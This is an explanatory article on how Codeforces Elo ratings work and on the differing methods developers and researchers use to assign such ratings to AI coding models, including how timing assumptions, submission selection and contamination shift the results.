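# Can AI systems be validly placed on human skill rating scales?

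## What does a human contest rating measure?

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock, and a judging server runs each program on a set of tests. The best-known venue is Codeforces, a website that Mikhail Mirzayanov launched in Russia in 2009. It holds a contest about once a week and gives everyone who competes a rating. AI developers also quote Codeforces ratings for their models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported a rating of 2724 for OpenAI's model o3, higher than 99.8% of the site's competitors. OpenAI estimated this rating by running the model on twelve past contests and calculating where it would have placed. Higher figures have followed. A year later, a Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), passed on a reported rating of 3455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

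A person rated 2724 holds the title of International Grandmaster, which covers ratings from 2600 to 2999. Whether that rating means the same thing for a program depends on what it measures in people, which is fairly narrow. A rating predicts how often one competitor will finish ahead of another in the same pool, meaning everyone linked by results against one another. It is not a count of problems solved or a grade against a fixed syllabus.

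### The Elo model

The arithmetic comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a system that the US Chess Federation took up in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. Elo treated a player's performance in any one game as a random draw around an average, and took the average to be the player's skill. Nobody can look at a sequence of moves and read off that skill directly, so the system infers it from wins, draws and losses. Elo first assumed that performances follow a normal distribution. The US federation later found that weaker players did better than this predicted and switched to the logistic curve, which gives the formula that most people now mean by the Elo model:

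P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The 400 sets the size of a point, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated competitor finishes ahead | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

This formula converts a rating such as 2724 into predictions of how often someone with that rating would finish ahead of particular opponents. A list of the site's leading users, shown in May 2026 beside the forum thread *Are the contestants here divided into 2 divisions or everyone can participate*, had Benq first at 3792 and the tenth-placed user at 3436. Someone with a true rating of 2724 in that pool would finish ahead of Benq in about one contest in 470, and ahead of the tenth-placed user in about one in 60.

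The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so the zero point is arbitrary and a rating of 3000 is not "twice" a rating of 1500. New Codeforces accounts once started at 1500. In 2020 MikeMirzayanov (the founder's username) lowered the starting rating to 1400 and began showing newcomers a rating of 0. The site still computes their results from 1400, and it closes the gap by adding 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating over their first six rounds. During those rounds, predictions are based on the underlying rating rather than the displayed one.

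The same player can have different ratings in different pools because each rating is relative to the opponents in that pool. In April 2018, for example, the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had two correct ratings, 2366 with FIDE and 2473 with the US federation.

### From two players to thousands

A chess game produces one result between two players, while a Codeforces round ranks thousands of entrants in a single list. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015), written by the site's founder, describes the site's rating method, which treats the standings as a very large number of simultaneous two-player results.

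The calculation begins with an expected place for each competitor, which Codeforces calls the seed. Codeforces uses the Elo formula to find the chance that each rival finishes ahead of the competitor, adds up these chances, and adds 1, because someone whom nobody beats comes 1st. Before one Division 1 round, the competitor known as tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

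An entrant's expected place depends on the gaps between ratings as well as their order. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's 2010 post, the site's original rating announcement, gave two extreme cases. A top entrant with 3000 points has an expected place very close to 1 if all the others have 1000, but close to the middle of the field if they all have 2999.

After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of the competitor's expected and actual places, which is the square root of their product. This mean is closer to the better place than an ordinary average would be. For example, a competitor who was expected to place 100th and wins gets a mean of 10 rather than about 50. The site then finds the rating at which the expected place would equal this mean, and moves the competitor's rating halfway to it.

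Suppose four contestants, A, B, C and D, have ratings of 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1400, and C wins, followed by A, B and D. Based on the ratings, C had a 91% chance of finishing behind A, 76% behind B and 24% behind D, so C's expected place was 1 + 0.91 + 0.76 + 0.24 = 2.91. The geometric mean of that and C's actual place, 1, is 1.71. A contestant would need a rating of 2025 to have an expected place of 1.71 against the same three rivals. C's rating moves halfway from 1600 to 2025, a gain of about 213 points.

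| Contestant | Rating before | Expected place | Actual place | Geometric mean | Rating that fits the mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 1.36 | 2 | 1.65 | 1865 | −67 |
| B | 1800 | 2.09 | 3 | 2.50 | 1649 | −75 |
| C | 1600 | 2.91 | 1 | 1.71 | 2025 | +213 |
| D | 1400 | 3.64 | 4 | 3.81 | 1265 | −67 |

D had the lowest rating and came last, but still lost 67 points because D had some chance of beating somebody. In a field of thousands, this matters little for people in the middle, but at the very top, first may be the only place that can raise a rating. With an expected place of 1.7, tourist would have lost points by coming second, since the geometric mean of 1.7 and 2 is about 1.84, which is worse than 1.7.

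The four changes don't quite cancel out, so Codeforces corrects them to keep ratings from drifting upwards over the years. It subtracts the same amount from every entrant, here about a point and a half, to bring the total change to zero or just below. It then deducts up to about 10 more points to keep the highest-rated group from gaining as a whole.

Points earned on the problems affect ratings only by determining the order of the standings, so the margin of victory makes no difference. C gains the same 213 rating points whether the win is narrow or by a wide margin.

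### Live ratings and performance ratings

The number beside a person's name on Codeforces is a live rating, which the platform updates by its own rules after each contest the person enters. A performance rating, by contrast, is the rating at which a contestant would be expected to achieve a particular result or set of results.

In the example, A came second. A competitor rated about 1746 would have an expected place of exactly 2 against B, C and D, so A's performance rating for the day is 1746. A's live rating fell from 2000 to 1933, roughly a quarter of the way to that figure. B performed at about 1482 and also moved about a quarter of the way there. *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, by the competitor rng_58 (2017), derives the same fraction from the formulas. The latest contest contributes half of the geometric mean, and the rating then moves half of the distance to the rating that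 mean implies, so about 25% of the new rating comes from the latest contest and 75% from everything earlier.

If that holds from one contest to the next, the last three contests carry nearly 60% of the weight, and a contest ten rounds back carries less than 2%. rng_58 thought this too volatile for people who have competed in a hundred contests, and preferred something closer to Glicko, a successor to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and makes smaller changes when the uncertainty is low. So a live rating is a kind of moving average that lags behind recent improvement and fluctuates with luck even when skill doesn't change.

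C won the contest, so its performance rating is, strictly speaking, infinite. No finite rating has an expected place of exactly 1, because every rival always has some small chance of finishing ahead. For the equivalent case in chess, a perfect tournament score, FIDE sets the performance rating at 800 points above the opponents' average rating. Pooling several contests usually removes the problem, unless the competitor wins them all.

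OpenAI's 2724 for o3 is a performance rating over a batch of contests. It doesn't build on an earlier rating in quarter-steps, so in some respects it is a cleaner measurement than a person's live rating. But the two are different measurements, and news reports that compare them rarely mention this.

### What a contest rewards

Since only places count, a rating measures whatever the scoring rules reward, and on Codeforces they reward more than solving problems. The user djm03178 has written a guide to the rules. In the standard format each problem has a starting value, which falls with every minute that passes. A failed attempt costs 50 points, though a solved problem never pays less than 30% of its starting value. In full, a problem with starting value x, solved in minute t of a contest lasting d minutes after w failed attempts, pays

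max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt/(250d)⌋ − 50w)

A 1,000-point problem in a two-hour contest loses 4 points a minute. Someone who solves it after half an hour with one failed attempt gets 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points, while someone who solves it on the first attempt with a minute left gets 524. Two people can solve the same problems and finish hundreds of places apart because one thinks and types faster.

During the contest, the site checks each program on only a subset of the tests, called pretests. It runs the full set afterwards, so a program that passed the pretests can still fail when it is too late to fix. Entrants can also "hack" one another by submitting an input meant to break someone else's program, which earns 100 points if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't.

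Easier rounds mostly use a format adapted from the ICPC, the main university team competition. Contestants are ranked by how many problems they solve, and speed only helps break ties. A tie goes to the contestant with the lower penalty, which is the total, over all solved problems, of the minutes taken plus 10 minutes for each failed attempt.

Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by rating. Division 1 is for people rated 1900 or more, Division 2 for those below 2100, Division 3 for those below 1600 and Division 4 for those below 1400. Some large rounds combine the first two. In *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)*, wakanda-forever (2026) announced a typical recent round, with seven problems initially worth 500 to 2,500 points, a time limit of two and a quarter hours, and rating changes only for those below 2100. Educational rounds are for the same group but use ICPC-style rules. In *Educational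 Codeforces Round 189*, chillingjellyfish (2026) promised six or seven problems in two hours. Stronger people may enter the lower divisions unofficially. When Division 4 began, MikeMirzayanov urged them to do this instead of registering new accounts to beat beginners.

Problems also have ratings, which MikeMirzayanov put on the same scale as competitors' ratings. A person whose rating equals the problem's has about a 50% chance of solving it in a typical round, and someone rated 400 points higher has about a 90% chance. A competitor rated 2724 should then solve about nine in ten problems rated around 2300 and about one in ten rated around 3100. This is the Elo formula with the problem in place of the opponent. *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, an earlier proposal by Codeforces users, defines a problem's rating as that of an imaginary contestant whose expected place equals the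 number of people who solved it.

Problem ratings are less precise than they look because they depend on who attempts each problem. MikeMirzayanov later acknowledged that the site had often overrated the hard problems in Division 3 rounds. Strong unofficial entrants had skipped these problems, and the calculation had counted each skipped problem as one they could not solve.

### What the number takes for granted

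A rating is only as good as its model's assumptions, which are that skill has one dimension, that it stays fairly stable, and that everyone in a connected pool competes under the same conditions. All three are roughly true of the people on Codeforces, but none can be taken for granted with an AI system.

The model is one-dimensional, so it predicts the odds of every pairing from a single number for each competitor. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then the model predicts that A beats C about nine times in ten, because the odds multiply. It cannot represent a C who loses to nearly everyone but usually beats A. Real competitors are better at some topics than others, and a round full of geometry favours those who are good at it, so a rating is an average over whatever mix of problems the setters tend to choose. Problems also differ in how well they separate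 strong competitors from weak ones. The user greateric has proposed an index for this, which is 1 for a problem that people solve at the rates the Elo curve predicts and 0 for one that is a coin toss whatever the solver's rating. A problem that scores 0 either adds noise to the standings or tests some skill that the rating misses.

Results from January can help predict results in March only if the competitor's ability is fairly stable. This is a reasonable assumption for people. rng_58 argued that someone may improve quite suddenly but that decline is slow, so one terrible contest is more likely to be bad luck than lost ability. With software, it is less obvious what counts as the same competitor. OpenAI obtained the 2724 rating from an early checkpoint of o3, but its results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, reported in the same paper, came from a later version with more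 recent training data that was also called o3.

The overlap between divisions illustrates the need for a connected pool. People rated from 1900 to 2099 can take rated part in both Division 1 and Division 2, and their results tie the two groups to one scale, though the ties can be loose. When the site changed its rules for new accounts, one user worried that someone might reach 2100 or more by entering only Division 3 and Division 4 rounds. Conditions aren't perfectly equal among people either. Entrants who submit nothing keep their old rating, so they can read the problems, work on a hard one in private, and submit only if it goes well. djm03178 lists this as a viable strategy, but others on the site have called it cheating.

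Still, human entrants face the same problems under the same time limit, and later contests tend to correct rating errors. Someone rated too high will tend to lose points in the next few rounds, and the rivals who finish ahead will tend to gain them. A simulated entry such as o3's has no effect on the human ratings, and its own rating isn't updated by later contests.

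## How is a rating computed for an AI that did not take part?

A simulated entry starts with the problems of a past contest. The developer collects the model's programs, and a judge runs them on the tests. The contest's scoring rules then convert the verdicts into a score, with assumptions about when the model would have submitted and how many tries it would have had. This gives a score and a list of solved problems but no rating, because the platform has never calculated one for the model. Since 2023, researchers have used at least four procedures to convert these results into a rating, and the choice of procedure can change the rating for the same result by hundreds of points.

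### Repeating the contest until the rating settles

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for GPT-3.5, both below the 5th percentile. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem. After each contest, it repeated the Elo update until the rating stopped changing, as if the model kept entering the same contest and getting the same result. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings.

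The four-person contest from the previous section shows why such a rating settles at the performance rating, leaving aside the small deductions that Codeforces makes to prevent drift. A, rated 2000, came second and dropped to 1933. If A kept coming second against the same three rivals, the Codeforces rule would lower the rating to about 1885, then to about 1850, and eventually to 1746, which is A's performance rating for that contest. The rating would stay there because A's expected place would then be 2, the same as the actual place.

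No finite rating fits a model that solves nothing, because it comes last and every update lowers its rating further. OpenAI recorded these cases as 0, and they made up about half of all simulations. If that share held for GPT-4, its other simulations must have averaged around 780. Its highest rating from a single contest was about 1300. GPT-4's rating of 392 is therefore largely a blend of ordinary low ratings and a floor that OpenAI chose, and a floor of 300 or −500 would have changed it substantially.

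In December 2023 the Codeforces user Chilli estimated a rating for AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind's competitive-programming system, from contest standings, without using a formula. Chilli found the accounts that had been submitting the system's programs. For one evaluation run, Chilli noted which problems the accounts had solved in each contest and after how many failed attempts, calculated the score, and looked up the corresponding rating in the standings. In one contest, three solved problems and a penalty of 118 corresponded to a rating of 1104. The average over 11 contests was 1630. A commenter thought the median would be a better summary than the mean, since someone rated 1778 would beat the system about half the time.

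### Rank inversion

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, turned that lookup into an equation. They work at Alibaba, and wanted one procedure that anybody could apply to any model. It has four steps:

1. Score the model's answers under the contest's own rules.
2. Insert the score into the final human standings and read off the model's place, m.
3. Find the rating r that solves the equation below, where r_1 to r_n are the ratings of the n people who took part.
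4. Repeat for every contest and average the results.

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the Elo probability that one person finishes ahead of a model rated r. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the solution. The calculation uses the model's score, the complete standings and everyone's rating, but not the model's earlier results.

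The printed equation has a small error. It sets the expected number of people ahead of the model equal to the model's place, m, but someone in place m has only m − 1 people ahead. Codeforces corrects for this by adding 1 to the sum. The error changes the rating by a point or less for a model in the middle of a field of thousands, but it has a larger effect near the top. For second place, the sum should be 1, and setting it to 2 lowers the model's rating by about 120 points.

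Quan and colleagues applied the procedure to 33 models on 54 contests held between May and November 2024. A program submitted every solution to Codeforces and recorded the site's verdict, so they didn't need their own copies of the tests, or their own checking programs for the roughly 30% of problems that accept more than one correct output. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578, which placed it ahead of about 89% of human participants.

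Quan and colleagues average performance ratings instead of running the platform's own update, arguing that both have the same expected value and that the average is much less noisy. For most models, the ratings from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and averaging 54 of them reduced the standard error to around 50. The average is less noisy, but by less than they claim. They treat the official update as a halfway move toward the latest performance rating, ignoring the geometric mean, and conclude that a live rating is as noisy as a single contest. A moving average that gives weight w to the newest result settles at w/(2 − w) times the single-contest variance, which is one seventh with the true weight of about a quarter. A person's live rating is therefore about as steady as an average over seven contests, and the standard error of an average over 54 is a bit more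 than a third of the live rating's.

### One rating for all contests at once

A month later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* described how OpenAI had arrived at 2724 for o3. OpenAI also began by placing the model in the standings of each contest. It then looked for the single rating that made the observed places most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate, and averaged so that contests with more entrants wouldn't count for more. (The printed formula for the chance of winning has lost the "1 +" from its denominator. Taken literally, it gives a competitor with a 400-point lead a probability of 10, so this is presumably a misprint.)

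For a single contest this is almost the same method as rank inversion. Suppose the model came in place m, and treat that as m − 1 lost pairings and a win in every other one. For any candidate rating, the Elo formula gives each of these results a probability, and multiplying them all together gives the likelihood. It peaks where the expected number of people ahead equals the actual number, which is to say where

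m − 1 = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

This is the equation from *CodeElo* with the error corrected. The two methods differ only when the rating is based on several contests. Rank inversion finds a rating for each contest and averages the ratings. If OpenAI's method averages the log-likelihoods, as its description suggests, it fits one rating to the places from all the contests together.

The likelihood shouldn't be used to judge the rating's precision, though. It treats a contest with 1,000 people as 1,000 independent games, but all 1,000 comparisons depend on a single performance by the AI. If the AI misreads an easy problem, for example, it loses to hundreds of people at once.

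OpenAI tested the method on people. It reports that the method recovers known human ratings from contest performance and gives similar values to a simpler approach that predicts a participant's rating from the share of problems they solved. This is the most direct evidence that any of these papers offers for its estimator. But OpenAI does not report how many people it tested, how far the estimates typically fell from the true ratings, or whether the errors were larger for higher-rated people. It could describe the ratings as recovered whether the typical error was 30 points or 150.

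The check also covers only the last step. It supports the claim that the arithmetic returns about the right rating when the place in the standings is correct. A human participant's score comes from actual submission times and failed attempts, but OpenAI had to construct o3's score from assumptions, and no test on human results can show whether those assumptions were right.

### Problems as opponents

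Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, set out a method that doesn't use the standings at all. It relies on the problem ratings that Codeforces publishes after each round. These are on the same scale as people's ratings, so a model rated r should solve a problem rated d with probability

π(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The calculation treats each problem as an opponent with a known rating, which the model beats by solving the problem. Its inputs are the problems' ratings and whether the model's program passed each one.

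Zheng and colleagues add a prior, which is a starting belief about the rating before any results come in. Theirs is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate is the r that maximises

Σ [y ln π(r) + (1 − y) ln(1 − π(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one. The sum rewards ratings that make the results likely, and the last term penalises ratings far from μ. One benefit is that the answer stays finite even for a model that solves everything or nothing. The standard error comes from how sharply the expression curves at its peak. Zheng and colleagues don't state which values of μ and σ they used, so nobody can tell how far the prior moved their figures.

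One reason they give for preferring this to other measures is that the result can be compared directly with the ratings of human competitors. They also object to ratings that assume instant submission, which they estimate adds 200 to 300 points. Their own formula doesn't use submission times, but time limits still affect the result through the problem ratings. A problem's rating is the rating of a competitor who would have a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. Many people run out of time before they reach the last problems, which makes those problems look harder than they would be for someone with more time.

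The third reason is that problems differ in difficulty. The best model tested, o4-mini-high, solved 75% of the problems on a technique called two pointers but only 37% of those on segment trees, a kind of data structure. The segment-tree problems were far harder, with an average rating of 2629 compared with 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating is 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

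Zheng and colleagues also say that a model that solves fewer but harder problems gets a higher rating than one that solves easy ones, even if their pass rates are the same. This is true when the two models face different problems, but false when they face the same ones. Apart from the effect of the prior, the expression above peaks at the rating where the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number, and *which* problems the model solved doesn't affect the result. A model that solves only the five hardest problems in a set gets the same rating as one that solves only the five easiest.

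This makes some of the published ratings puzzling. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25.4% of the medium problems and 70.4% of the easy ones, while o3-mini solved 16.9% and 77.5%. Neither solved any of the hard ones. If the easy and medium tiers had 71 problems each, which fits the percentages, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68 problems in total and o3-mini solved 67. Yet their ratings are 1992 and 1777, respectively. One extra problem can't account for a 215-point difference under this formula, so the ratings must be based on either a different set of problems from the pass rates or a different method. According to the caption above the ratings, they come from head-to-head comparisons with human participants.

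### Later uses of rank inversion

Rank inversion has caught on with other research groups. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used it to rate two small Nvidia models on 51 contests from the first seven months of 2025. Their addition concerns failed attempts. They generated eight solutions per problem all at once, so there was no natural order in which the model would have submitted them. If k of N solutions are correct and every order is equally likely, the expected number of failures before the first success is

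(N − k) / (k + 1)

because the k correct solutions divide the incorrect ones into k + 1 groups of equal expected size, and only the first group comes before a success. With seven correct solutions out of eight, this is one eighth of a failure. At 50 points per failure, a 500-point problem then pays 493.75. This is less noisy than drawing one order at random, although it produces scores that no human entrant could get.

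These ratings still depend on convention when a model finishes last. In one Division 1 round, the larger of the two models solved no problems and came last of 857. No rating solves the equation in that case, because the sum can never reach the size of the field. OpenAI recorded such a result as 0 in 2023, but Wang and colleagues list it as 938. Finishing first causes a similar problem.

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a system of four cooperating agents that plan, write, test and attack a solution. It inserted the system into the standings of 12 rounds with 76 problems and calculated a rating from its place, as in *CodeElo*. The rating settled above 3000 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model, while the same models without the agents stayed between 2700 and 2850. All six ratings come from the same calculation on the same contests,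 so the gap between the versions with and without agents is better supported than the ratings themselves.

The ratings also depend on the problems being new to the models. OpenAI's list of test contests dates Round 942 to April 2024 and Round 969 to August 2024, so Solvita's rounds, numbered 952 to 963, took place between those dates, about two years before the paper. Li and colleagues describe the rounds as later than the models' training data, but solutions were public long before developers trained the 2026 models.

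A rating reported second-hand, such as the 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, could have come from any of these procedures, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### One result, several ratings

A hypothetical contest shows how much the methods' results can differ. It has six problems, rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and 1,000 human entrants. A model solves the four easiest problems on the first attempt and fails the other two. Forty people score higher, all by solving the 2400-rated problem, and another 110 solve exactly the same four problems as the model. If the model's assumed submission times put it ahead of all 110, it places 41st.

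For rank inversion, try a rating of 2200 and then one of 2400:

| Rivals' rating | Number of rivals | Expected ahead of a model rated 2200 | Expected ahead of a model rated 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 50 | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| 2000 | 150 | 36.0 | 13.6 |
| 1600 | 300 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 1200 | 300 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 84.2 | 41.9 |

The total is far too high for 41st place at a rating of 2200 and nearly right at 2400. It reaches 41 at 2406. Using the corrected count of 40 people ahead, as maximum likelihood does, gives a rating of 2412.

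The problem-based method needs only the six results:

| Problem rating | Result | Chance of solving at 2000 | Chance of solving at 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Solved | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| 1200 | Solved | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 1600 | Solved | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| 2000 | Solved | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 2400 | Not solved | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 2800 | Not solved | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Expected number solved | 4 solved | 3.50 | 4.00 |

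Without a prior, the estimate is 2201, about 200 points below the rank-based one. With a prior centred on 1500 with a standard deviation of 500, it falls to 2048. The prior's centre and standard deviation are made up for illustration, but they aren't extreme, and six problems are too few to outweigh the prior. After ten contests with the same result, the estimate would rise back to 2182.

Most of the gap between 2406 and 2201 comes from the 110 people who solved the same problems. Rank inversion depends on where the model stands among them, and the problem-based method doesn't:

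| Model's position among the 110 | Place | Rank inversion | Problem-based, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of all of them | 41st | 2406 | 2201 |
| In the middle | 96th | 2158 | 2201 |
| Behind all of them | 151st | 2000 | 2201 |

The rank-based ratings run from about 2000 to about 2400 because these are the ratings of the hardest problem the model solved and the easiest one it missed, respectively. A problem's rating is that of an imaginary contestant whose expected place matches the number of solvers, so a model placed just behind everyone who solved the 2400-rated problem is rated about 2400. The programs are the same in all three rows, and only the assumed timing differs. AlphaCode 2's rating in Codeforces Round 880 also depended on assumed timing. Chilli put its performance at 2196 but noted that everyone down to 1640 had solved the same problems.

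The methods can also differ in how they combine contests. Suppose the model places 401st in a second contest with the same field. That place alone corresponds to a rating of 1548. Averaging it with 2412 gives 1980. Fitting one rating to both places gives 1847, because that rating has to match the average number of people ahead, and the bad contest adds 400 people to the count while the good one adds only 40. A model with very uneven results therefore gets a higher rating under *CodeElo*'s averaging than under a joint fit.

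OpenAI published o3's result on every problem in its 12 test contests, which allows the same comparison with real results. The model solved 73 of the 102 problems. Putting the listed problem ratings into the problem-based formula, without a prior, gives a rating of about 2830, with a standard error of about 70. This is roughly 100 points above the official 2724. One likely reason is that OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved each problem. Nearly everyone solves the easy problems, so the median solver of those is much slower than someone rated 2700.

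The higher figure is also sensitive to two problems that o3 missed. Both came last in their rounds, where the hardest problem normally goes, but their listed ratings are only 1900 and 2000. The formula therefore treats them as problems that o3 should almost never miss. Without them, the estimate rises to about 2890.

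## Is a simulated entry the same test as a live one?

Every procedure for rating an AI system starts from a contest score, and in a simulated entry the developer decides much of what goes into that score. A live contestant works against one clock, gets only provisional verdicts until the round ends, and has never seen the problems. A simulated entry may differ on all three points. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for Solvita and describe their figure as an estimate for particular contests, not an official account rating. Most of the differences raise an AI system's rating and a few lower it, but researchers have measured only some of them.

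### Time

Codeforces gives earlier solutions higher scores, but a model's answers to an old contest have no submission times, so the developer has to assign them. In *CodeElo*, Quan and colleagues treated every answer as if it had arrived in the first minute. No person could even type the solutions that fast, so this assumption raises the rating. Zheng and colleagues estimate this advantage at 200 to 300 points but don't show how they reached that figure.

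OpenAI scored o3 more cautiously. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* notes that o3's real speed would have given it a higher rating, assuming enough processors to generate all its candidate programs at once. OpenAI didn't publish that rating, so the size of the difference is unknown.

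These details were not yet public in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3. In a Codeforces post, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) argued that a fast model could reach this level without solving any problems rated near 2700. For each of eight recent rounds, raoxj found the score of the contestant whose performance rating was closest to 2727. raoxj then considered which problems a model would need to solve to match that score if it started with the easiest and solved each one on the first attempt and within the first minute. In the seven rounds with known problem ratings, the last problem it needed was rated between 2100 and 2500.

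Codeforces Round 990 (Div. 1) is an example. The target score was 2,492 points. raoxj's figures imply that the first two problems were worth 1,250 points together and the third was worth 1,500. An instant solver would get all 1,250 points from the first two problems and need 1,242 more, or 83% of the value of the third problem, which was rated only 2100.

The platform's rules support the arithmetic. Under the formula in djm03178's guide, a solution earns 76% of the problem's starting value halfway through a round and 52% at the end. MikeMirzayanov's formal contest rules set the same rate for a two-hour round. In a round of that length, the model in the example could spend 43 minutes on the third problem and still reach the target.

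raoxj overstates one step. The post says that people usually solve a problem at their own level in the second half of a contest, and so get less than 60% of its value. In fact, the price doesn't fall to 60% until five sixths of the time has passed. This doesn't affect the table, which uses the contestants' actual scores. In a less favourable version, where the model makes one failed attempt on every problem, it needs the same problems but has to solve the last one 10 to 15 percentage points more often.

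A performance of 2727 need not involve solving any 2700-rated problems, but this is partly true of people as well. The three problems in Round 990 were together worth 2,750 points. Someone who solved them without a failed attempt, on average about a fifth of the way through the round, would also have scored around 2,492. People earn high ratings by solving moderately hard problems quickly, which takes skill and practice, whereas a model's speed can be assumed or can come from more processors.

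o3 turned out not to fit raoxj's hypothetical model. Its test contests had eleven problems with ratings from 2700 to 2900, and it solved eight of them. Someone with a true rating of 2724 would be expected to solve about four. It was allowed ten submissions per problem, however, and it chose them from a large number of candidates.

OpenAI's use of median scores also largely preserves a model's advantage of being able to work on all the problems at once, while a person has to divide the contest time among them. The median times account for this to some extent, because the contestants had usually worked on other problems first. But o3 got credit for every problem it could solve, including eight of the nine in Codeforces Global Round 26, with no check that the total work would have fitted into one contest. This raises its rating, probably most in rounds with many problems, but nobody has measured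 by how much.

### Attempts and selection

People may also submit more than once, so repeated attempts are not unfair in themselves. On hard problems, failed attempts lose few points relative to what a solution earns. A 2,500-point problem solved halfway through a round, after nine failures, still earns 1,450 points (1,900 at that time, minus 450 for the failures), while giving up earns none. Few people have ten different ideas for a hard problem, but a model can produce thousands of programs. Its rating then depends on how many it may submit and how well it chooses among them.

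OpenAI made o1-ioi by further training its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. In simulated Codeforces contests with ten submissions per problem, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. The rating rose to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, which are the examples printed with each problem, and to 2214 with the full selection method.

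At the IOI, where each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and OpenAI grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every input. OpenAI then ranked the groups using a scoring function it had trained, with deductions for programs that failed the tests, and submitted the top-ranked programs first.

Most of the gain on Codeforces came from the simplest stage, running a program on the printed examples, which raised the rating by 285 points, from 1807 to 2092. Any sensible contestant does this before submitting, so in that respect 2092 is a fairer comparison with people than 1807.

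At the IOI itself, o1-ioi competed under the contestants' conditions, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

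The difference between an average contestant and a gold medallist was therefore due to the submission limit. With 10,000 submissions, selection is left to the official judge, which makes no errors. o1-ioi's own selection recovered only 57 of the roughly 206 points that separated random choice from unlimited submission. The limit mattered less for a stronger model. In a test after the event, a later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem.

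For the 2724 rating, o3 generated 1,162 programs per problem. A trained scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted the top ten in order until one passed. On problem E of the Good Bye 2023 round, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put a correct program first.

OpenAI published the number of correct programs for each of the 102 problems, so we can estimate how much selection and extra submissions added to the rating. The ratings below come from the problem-based formula without a prior, which gave about 2830 for o3's full result, so they are about 100 points higher than ratings on OpenAI's scale.

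| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 46 | 2110 |
| Ten, chosen at random | 62 | 2530 |
| One, the top-ranked | 62 | 2530 |
| Ten, the top-ranked | 73 | 2830 |
| All 1,162 | 79 | 3000 |

One top-ranked program did as well as ten random ones, and the two advantages together were worth about 700 points. The ranking missed a correct program on only six of the 79 problems where one existed.

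Whether this makes 2724 too high depends on what the rating is supposed to describe. Contest rules don't limit how many drafts a person may write and discard before submitting, so private selection is a form of thinking, although 1,162 complete drafts per problem is far more than a person could write. The rating fairly describes o3 combined with its sampling and ranking, but it is misleading for someone who asks o3 for one answer. A single answer was nearly 50% likely to be right on these problems, which corresponds to a rating hundreds of points lower.

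Other models show gains of a similar size. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating at the medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and tools for running code. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points, but this probably overstates the effect of tools. They associate OpenAI's figure with the high reasoning setting, which scored 323 points above medium in their own single-attempt tests. The time assumptions may also have differed.

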